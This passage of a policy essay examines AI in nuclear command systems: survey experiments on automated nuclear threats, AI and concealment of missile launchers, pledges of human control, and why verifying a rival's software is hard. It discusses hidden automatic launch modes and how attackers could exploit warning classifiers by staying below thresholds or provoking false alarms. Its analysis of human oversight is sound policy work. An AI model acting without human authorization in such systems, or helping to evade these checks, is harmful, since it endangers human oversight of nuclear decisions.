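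To measure the threat's credibility, participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. They also said how strongly they would support Britain crossing it, which measured their willingness to back down. Finally, they estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO held back.

The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and used milder versions of the text, which left out the sentences about who would make the final decision because a real system might include an override. In October 2024, 117 MPs read both milder versions in random order. The table shows the effect of automation in each study.

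| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher (20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9%) | Slightly higher, but not statistically significant | Higher (support for crossing the line about 9 points lower) |
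| Fear of accidental use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

These effects are modest. In the first study, between 42% and 47% of participants still supported crossing the line. The 9-point difference among the MPs amounts to about ten people. Automation made the public see the threat as more credible in both studies, but it clearly affected their willingness to back down only in the study with the stronger wording.

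In the first study, automation raised people's estimate of the danger of crossing the line by 12.3 points, but it raised their estimate of the danger of an accident if NATO held back by slightly more. By those estimates, backing down reduced the danger no more under the automated threat than under the ordinary one, yet more people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might itself persuade a target to give way. That would make sense if Russia would then turn the system off, but Putin's threat included no such promise. People may simply have found the whole situation more frightening.

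The MPs became more willing to back down even though they did not find the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate of the threat's credibility when a machine was involved, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and they may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse with voters for backing down.

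The first explanation matters more here because it would mean that uncertainty can deter even when the expected danger stays the same. In a strict calculation of expected harm, a 39% estimate counts the same however confident the MP is in it. But many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, so the explanation is plausible. It remains untested because the study did not measure how confident MPs were in their estimates.

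The design sets a stricter limit on what the results can show about uncertainty, because participants learned that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. The studies therefore compared a known automated threat with a known human one, and nobody had to decide whether Putin was bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this design deliberately. They acknowledge that doubt could make an automated threat less effective, and they leave that question to later research.

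*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* nevertheless argues that a state might consider backing down if it saw a reasonable chance that the system was real. The paper's surveys cannot confirm this. If a person who thought the system was 20% likely to exist averaged the two versions, weighted by that probability, the 12.3-point increase in credibility would shrink to about 2.5 points. Real people might react more strongly, or entirely dismiss the claim that the system exists.

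The scenario also shows that a threat that deters is not always good for peace, because Putin's threat protects an invasion and succeeds if NATO abandons an ally. Schwartz and Horowitz note that observers could call this either deterrence or compellence (forcing an opponent to change course). The studies did not test whether automation makes a purely defensive threat, like Perimeter's, more effective.

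### Uncertainty that does not require automated launch

Uncertainty about where a state's weapons are could also deter an attack. In the 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty*, Geist argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. Much of the fear about AI assumes that it will make them vulnerable. In the 1990s the chief of staff of the US Air Force predicted that it would become possible to target anything moving on the surface of the earth, and some analysts now expect AI to make this possible for missile launchers and submarines.

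*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, gives Geist's two main reasons for doubting this. One is that sensors fail and enemies plant false information. An analyst therefore needs a theory of which data to ignore, and cannot get one from more data of the same doubtful quality.

The other reason comes from theoretical computer science. Each new piece of data has to fit with all the others, and the work of combining them can grow too fast for any computer to keep up. Suppose satellites photograph ten identical launchers on three occasions. There are about 13 trillion ways to match up the vehicles in the three sets of pictures, and with eleven launchers there are 121 times as many. An attacker can't use the answer if the launchers have moved by the time it arrives.

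Geist also expects states to defend themselves. A state knows its own launchers better than an attacker does, so it can use simulations to test which decoys and tricks would work. Lin gives the example of bomber crews, who responded to radar by jamming it, dropping metal strips that produced false echoes, and flying low. Geist thinks AI would be most useful to the side that is hiding. He calls systems that deliberately create confusion "fog-of-war machines", an idea that Karadeniz (2025), in a review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, singles out as original.

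Other analysts disagree. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, has warned that sensors everywhere and the analysis of huge data sets are making retaliatory forces vulnerable. Paul Bracken thinks AI may at last be able to combine data from many kinds of sensors into a clear picture. James Johnson expects AI to make hunting mobile nuclear weapons faster, cheaper and more effective.

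Lin admires the book but notes that its argument from computer science applies to the worst case. An attacker might never face that case, and might need only an approximate answer. In the example of the launchers, a program could rule out most of the 13 trillion matches because trucks keep to roads and can only drive so fast. But Lin adds that an approximation can go badly wrong if its assumptions are false. A defender who knew those assumptions could break them by sending a few launchers across open country.

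Even if Geist is right about what computers can do, a president who sees a map that appears to show every enemy launcher with certainty may not ask how many of the symbols are decoys. Poorer states may also be unable to afford enough decoys, or may not know whether theirs work.

If concealment works, it has a large advantage over an automated launch system because the defender can leave the decision to retaliate with people. An attacker who can't be sure of destroying every missile still has to expect retaliation. The defender can also admit that it uses decoys without revealing which launchers are real. Deception becomes more dangerous when it affects early warning, because a trick meant to protect missiles might look like preparations for an attack.

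### What the deterrent would cost

An automated response reduces the danger of nuclear war only if the attacks it prevents outnumber the false launches it causes. Suppose that a state faces a 2% chance of attack during a crisis and that a known automatic response would halve it. The system would make the crisis safer only if its chance of a false launch were below 1%. If the state's weapons were well protected and the chance of attack were only 0.2%, the limit would be 0.1%, and nobody could confirm such low figures before a real crisis.

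The balance looks better for the insecure states that Horowitz expects to take more risks with AI. But a small nuclear power may have few satellites and radars to check an alarm with, so the state with the most to gain from an automated response could also be among the most likely to launch by mistake.

A state that only pretends to have an automated system avoids the accidents a real one could cause. But a rival that believed the bluff might build one in response. If two states had such systems, a false launch by one could set off the other's.

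The 2023 survey found no sign that automated threats made the public more supportive of military spending or more opposed to nuclear disarmament than ordinary nuclear threats did. This offers little reassurance, because both kinds of threat left people alarmed and few in favour of disarmament, which left little room for a difference. Governments may also react more strongly than the public. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that any harm from such reactions would come slowly, while the advantage in a crisis would be immediate. A leader close to defeat would have little reason to worry about an arms race several years away.

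If the rival crosses their line, leaders who bluffed about automation must also choose between exposing the bluff by doing nothing and ordering the launch themselves. Each exposed bluff would make later announcements harder to believe, including true ones. A state that really had automated its response could then warn a rival who dismisses the warning and crosses the line, leaving no time to stop the machine.

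## Declarations and measures that could reduce the uncertainty

A government that wants to reassure a rival must convince it that no machine can launch the government's weapons, but a government that had built such a machine might make the same claim. So far, governments have relied mostly on public declarations. Analysts have also proposed confidence-building measures, which are declarations, exchanges or procedures meant to reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their weapons.

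### What governments have promised

In a working paper submitted to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 contained a similar promise to keep a human "in the loop". When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they stressed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

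The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a demand that has no legal force.

| Text | Wording on human control | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| British–French–US working paper, July 2022 | "human control and involvement" | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | a human "in the loop" | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
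| US–China statement, November 2024 | "human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" | Nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole |

The US–China wording is the narrowest. If a classifier reported an attack and officers passed the report on without checking it, a president who then ordered retaliation would still control "the decision". The working paper would also require a person to be involved in preparing the warning, because the warning is critical to informing the decision. But an officer who approved every report without reading it might count as involved.

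The US–China wording would not clearly have ruled out Perimeter either. If duty officers in the bunker made the final choice, people controlled the decision. Even if the trigger was automatic, Soviet leaders could have argued that they made the decision when they switched the system on.

The American review is the only one of the four texts that explicitly covers decisions to end nuclear use, which could matter if a war ended before a weapon as slow as Poseidon reached its target. The review is also the only text that specifies who decides. A government could keep the promises in the other texts while giving dozens of officers predelegated authority to start a nuclear war, because those officers are human.

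All four texts concern the delegation of decisions to machines. None commits a government to disclosing how its AI systems work or how far its officers rely on them. A state could keep all of these promises even if its warning classifier raised a false alarm every week and its officers believed each alarm.

The texts lack agreed definitions even on delegation. SIPRI reports that states have yet to define which actions must remain under human oversight. Some may take "human control" to mean that a person must approve an action, while others may take it to mean that a person supervises the system and can step in (a "human on the loop"). States also disagree about what a nuclear command system includes. According to SIPRI, the Chinese term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American term also covers the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and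 decision-making. American and Chinese officials could therefore both accept the UN wording but disagree about whether it applies to a warning satellite.

*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) describes how hard it has been to win support for the broader promise. The United States included it in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023. American officials removed it before the formal launch in November, because talks with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The wording returned in September 2024 in a non-binding document from an international summit on responsible military AI. More than 60 countries, including Pakistan, endorsed the document. China attended the summit but did not endorse it. So although China has accepted human control over the decision itself, it has not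 publicly accepted human control over the information that leads to the decision.

### Russia's position and the votes at the United Nations

Russia has made no comparable pledge, although the United States publicly urged it to in 2024. The closest Russian statement came from the Defence Ministry researchers who wrote in 2021 that officials should make the final decision, but those researchers were not setting policy. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has argued that each state should choose its own form of human control.

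Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico drafted resolution 80/23, according to United Nations records. In it, the Assembly demanded human control and urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines confirming that AI-enabled command systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asked them to explain, as far as national security allowed, how they put this into practice.

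The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents were Argentina, Britain, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China abstained. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour.

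Britain, France and the United States thus opposed a resolution whose central demand resembled their own 2022 promise. They may have objected to other parts of it, since it applies to whole command systems, calls for published doctrines, and describes the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use. The American delegation did explain its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general, which it feared would lead to "a global governance regime" for the technology. A vote against the nuclear resolution is therefore poor evidence that a state has automated anything, and the fact that Britain and North Korea both opposed it does not show that they treat launch authority alike.

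RSIS thinks the resolution was still worthwhile because it created a forum for further talks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, puts more weight on rivalry and uneven commitments among the states that would have to carry out the resolution.

In 2026 much of the public pressure came from states without nuclear weapons. In June, UN members held their first UN-sponsored meeting devoted to military AI, an informal exchange in Geneva (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). In November, Mexico's foreign minister said his country was promoting an initiative to stop AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, 2026). In December, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all nuclear arsenals (Daily Sitka Sentinel,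 *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026). The nuclear powers did not attend that conference (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026).

Relations between the nuclear powers were less encouraging. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. That September, Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that nuclear-weapon states had still not held sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice.

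In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they helped to analyse vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This statement came closer to describing reliance on AI than any of the pledges did. A foreign analyst would learn from it that the command values these tools, but not how it would manage without them.

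### Why convincing evidence is dangerous to give

Arms control treaties usually back promises with inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states so often refuse them. Monitoring must make a state's weapons visible enough to assure its rival that it is complying, but not so visible that the rival could use the information to attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies both conditions:

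least transparency that would convince the rival ≤ most transparency the state can safely allow

Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. In Iraq, inspectors who searched thoroughly enough to rule out hidden weapons could also learn things that would help the United States attack the regime.

The two conditions are easy to meet for some weapons. The superpowers could count each other's missile submarines by satellite while the submarines were under construction or in port, and the count did not help either side find them at sea. AI in a nuclear command system is much harder to inspect safely, whichever of the three unknowns the rival asks about.

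To prove that its warning classifier won't mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one, a state would have to show inspectors what data the classifier uses, where its alarm threshold lies and which test cases it gets wrong. A rival with that information could design an attack to stay below the threshold, or provoke harmless false alarms until officers stopped believing the system.

To prove that its forces don't rely on the classifier, the state could invite foreign officers to watch an exercise with the software switched off. But the visitors would see the backup radars, telephone lines and paper plans, and would learn what else to attack. To prove that a person must approve every launch, the state would have to show where that person works and how the approval reaches the missiles. An attacker who knew this might prevent any retaliation by killing the person or cutting the link.

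The trade-off is probably worst for the states that cause the most concern. A government confident in its second-strike capability can reveal much about its command system and still expect to retaliate, but one that fears losing its arsenal in the first hour can reveal very little. Horowitz expects governments with that fear to be the most tempted by automation.

Cryptography might ease the problem. Wehsener and colleagues list zero-knowledge proofs among the tools that workshop participants suggested. Such a proof lets one party show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A state would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one version of its classifier. It could then prove that this version had reached a certain accuracy on an agreed set of test cases, without revealing the model's internal values. Computer scientists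 had demonstrated such proofs for image classifiers by 2021.

The method has limits in nuclear warning. The two governments would have to agree on test cases, and a state that supplied realistic data on its own missiles would reveal how they look to a sensor. If the rival could choose the cases and see each answer, it could search for the classifier's blind spots. A good score would also be little evidence of how the classifier would perform in a war that the test cases did not resemble, and the test would not assess the officers.

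### Could a state prove it has no hidden automatic mode?

A government might settle for a narrower assurance, that its rival's weapons cannot launch without a human order. To provide it, the rival would have to establish four things:

1. The software that inspectors examine has no automatic launch mode.
2. The same software is running in the command posts.
3. No other system can send a launch order.
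4. Nobody will install a different version after the inspectors leave.

The state might manage the first. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small, rule-based program will never take a forbidden action. They can't do this for a large learned model, but they might only need to do it for a simple program placed between the model and the missiles to block any order without a human's code. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, and such a program could be one of these firebreaks.

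The second is harder, because inspectors would have to trust the equipment they used to identify the running program. The third would require searching the whole country for a system that might fit in a single bunker. The fourth is a promise about the future that an engineer could break in minutes.

An inspection that finds nothing would therefore lower a rival's estimate only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden automatic mode. If the mode exists, there is a 30% chance that it is in the part of the system the inspectors may examine, and a 90% chance that they would find it there. Inspectors would then find an existing mode only 27% of the time. If they find nothing, the rival's estimate should fall from 20% to about 15%.

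Perimeter would have been even harder to rule out. Soviet officers said they kept it switched off in peacetime, so inspectors might have found sensors, radios and rockets that all had innocent explanations.

A state can offer better proof by changing its weapons instead of opening its software. No program can launch a warhead stored in a bunker miles from its missile. Inspectors could check that the warheads were there, and satellites might detect the vehicles that came to collect them. Kimball likewise urges nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. But the inspectors would learn where the warheads were, and an attacker might destroy them before crews could load them. Separate storage also wouldn't work for submarines on patrol, which have to carry their warheads with them. A state that stored its warheads separately would not have to prove what its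 software does, but it would still face the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

### Measures that fall short of proof

Other measures demand less of the two sides. The table compares six of them.

| Measure | Unknown it reduces | What a state reveals | Can a rival check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions of human control | Delegation | Which actions it thinks a person must approve | The text, but not whether the state follows it |
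| Notification of major changes | Function, sometimes delegation | That a system has changed, and roughly how | Rarely, because software changes are invisible |
| Exchanges on testing practice | Function | Methods and standards, but not results | Partly, by questioning the other side's engineers |
| National fail-safe reviews | All three, but mainly for the state itself | Nothing, unless it publishes a summary | Whether a review took place, but seldom how good it was |
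| Incident agreements | Function and delegation in conventional forces | Rules for how its ships, aircraft and drones behave | Yes, whenever the two forces meet |
| Crisis hotlines | Whether an event was an order or a fault | Whatever its leaders choose to say | That the line works, but not that the message is true |

Shared definitions are the easiest of these measures, since a government can describe a rule without describing any equipment. A useful text would list actions such as raising the alert level, unlocking weapons, choosing targets and transmitting an order, and specify whether a person must approve each one or only be able to stop it. Governments would still have to trust one another to follow the rules, but they could recognize a violation if a spy or defector revealed one.

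Notifying the other side of major changes to an AI system has a good precedent in missile testing. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow tell each other at least 24 hours before they launch a long-range ballistic missile. Each side's satellites can detect the launch, so a false or missing notice would soon be discovered. Outsiders would not see a software update, so they could not check a notice about one in the same way. The two sides would also struggle to agree on what counted as a major change, because a small edit can matter more than replacing all the computers. A notice could also help an attacker by identifying the week in which officers were least familiar with their system.

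A notice about an AI system would also have to reach the rival's warning officers, not just its foreign ministry, to affect how they interpreted an event. In January 1995 Norway told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the message did not get to the Russian radar crews, and they raised an alarm that reached President Yeltsin.

States have a common interest in discussing how they test their software, since none wants a rival's system to mistake an exercise for an attack. The technical participants in Wehsener and colleagues' project believed that states could set common testing standards without revealing sensitive methods. Engineers could discuss how they look for corrupted data, how often they retest a model after an update, or how they train officers to question it. Sharing data would be harder, because recordings of a state's own missile flights might help a rival's classifier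 recognize harmless tests but could also help it track those missiles in a war.

Good standards would not by themselves make the systems safe. Wehsener and colleagues also recommend teams that attack a state's own AI to find its weaknesses, partly because "we will not be able to certify our way to AI Safety". A state could describe its tests honestly and still be wrong about what its software would do.

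A state can address this problem in its own forces through fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks of how well it has protected its nuclear systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews, which were that systems behaved largely as their designers intended, that human judgement was central to decisions, and that engineers could test the technology adequately. Earlier reviewers could also examine most equipment piece by piece, whereas AI may affect many parts of a nuclear force at once. A review would need both nuclear operators and the people who build advanced models, because many operators don't understand the models and the builders generally don't understand nuclear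 operations.

A review can do more about reliance than the other measures can. Reviewers with access to secret systems could trace where AI had contributed to a warning or a target list, and switch off software in an exercise to see what failed. They should look for cases like the reported one involving the Chinese ship, in which a chatbot's finding reached commanders as an ordinary intelligence report. The rival would learn little of this, but it would be safer if the reviewers fixed the problems they found, even if it never heard about the repairs. A state can therefore begin a review without its rival's agreement.

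Kimball would go further and require military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. These reports could give rivals some evidence about all three unknowns, but the trade-off applies again to any report detailed enough to be convincing.

Incident agreements would apply mainly to conventional forces, where a faulty drone might start a crisis. The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) cites as an example of superpower cooperation to avoid miscalculation. It set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft that met at sea, and each side could see whether the other obeyed. Rules for autonomous systems could specify how close they may approach, what signals they give and where they may not go. CNAS notes that people, unlike machines, can follow a general instruction to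 defend a territorial claim without starting a war. A specific rule about distance therefore suits a machine better than an appeal to good sense. But a drone's compliance in peacetime would not guarantee its compliance in a crisis, because its software could be changed.

A hotline is most useful after something has gone wrong. Leaders can use it to explain that nobody ordered a drone attack, though the other side may not believe them. Wehsener and colleagues therefore also list other channels, including lines between local commanders, emergency teams for AI incidents, and joint data centres. In a joint centre, officers from both countries could compare warning data. If one country's classifier indicated five missiles, its officers could ask whether the other country's sensors had detected any launch. Neither country would need to reveal how its classifier worked. The officers would still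 have to decide whether to believe data from the country they suspected of attacking them, so the centre would help most with false alarms in peacetime, when trust was higher.

### Promises that nobody can check

Since none of these measures can fully verify what a rival's software does, governments have to decide how much an unverified promise is worth.

A declaration that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons may have its greatest effect on the state that makes it. Once a president has made that promise, officials can write it into contracts and training, and an officer who sees a colleague breaking it has grounds to object. The US Congress made it American policy, in a defence law for 2025, that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Foreign governments can't inspect the systems the law covers, but they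 can read the law and notice if Congress repeals it.

Public pledges also make secret automation riskier for the government that attempts it. Soviet leaders broke no such pledge when they built Perimeter, but a government that had signed one would face a worse scandal if an insider revealed its system, as Korobushin did with Perimeter. Even a vague pledge can give diplomats a starting point for further talks. Su and colleagues think the US–China statement at least affirmed China's position, although they could not say how either side would put it into practice.

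Critics reply that a promise about the final decision focuses on the wrong thing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has left them too little time to do otherwise. A government reassured by a truthful promise might go ahead with a missile exercise it would otherwise have cancelled, unaware that the rival's officers approved whatever their software reported.

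Promises may not outlast the leaders who make them. The main American pledge on AI dates from the Biden administration's posture review, which the Trump administration has not replaced, so foreign planners have to guess whether the pledge still describes American policy.

Some governments may also prefer to keep their rivals unsure. A former senior American official told Wehsener and colleagues that "uncertainty decreases stability", but leaders who think uncertainty protects them from attack will see little reason to reduce it. They might sign a broad declaration but refuse any measure that would reveal more.

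The danger of false assurance depends largely on what the other side infers from a promise. After the statement in Lima, an American planner could reasonably think a Chinese machine was less likely to order a launch, but would have no more reason than before to believe that Chinese officers could recognize a false alarm.
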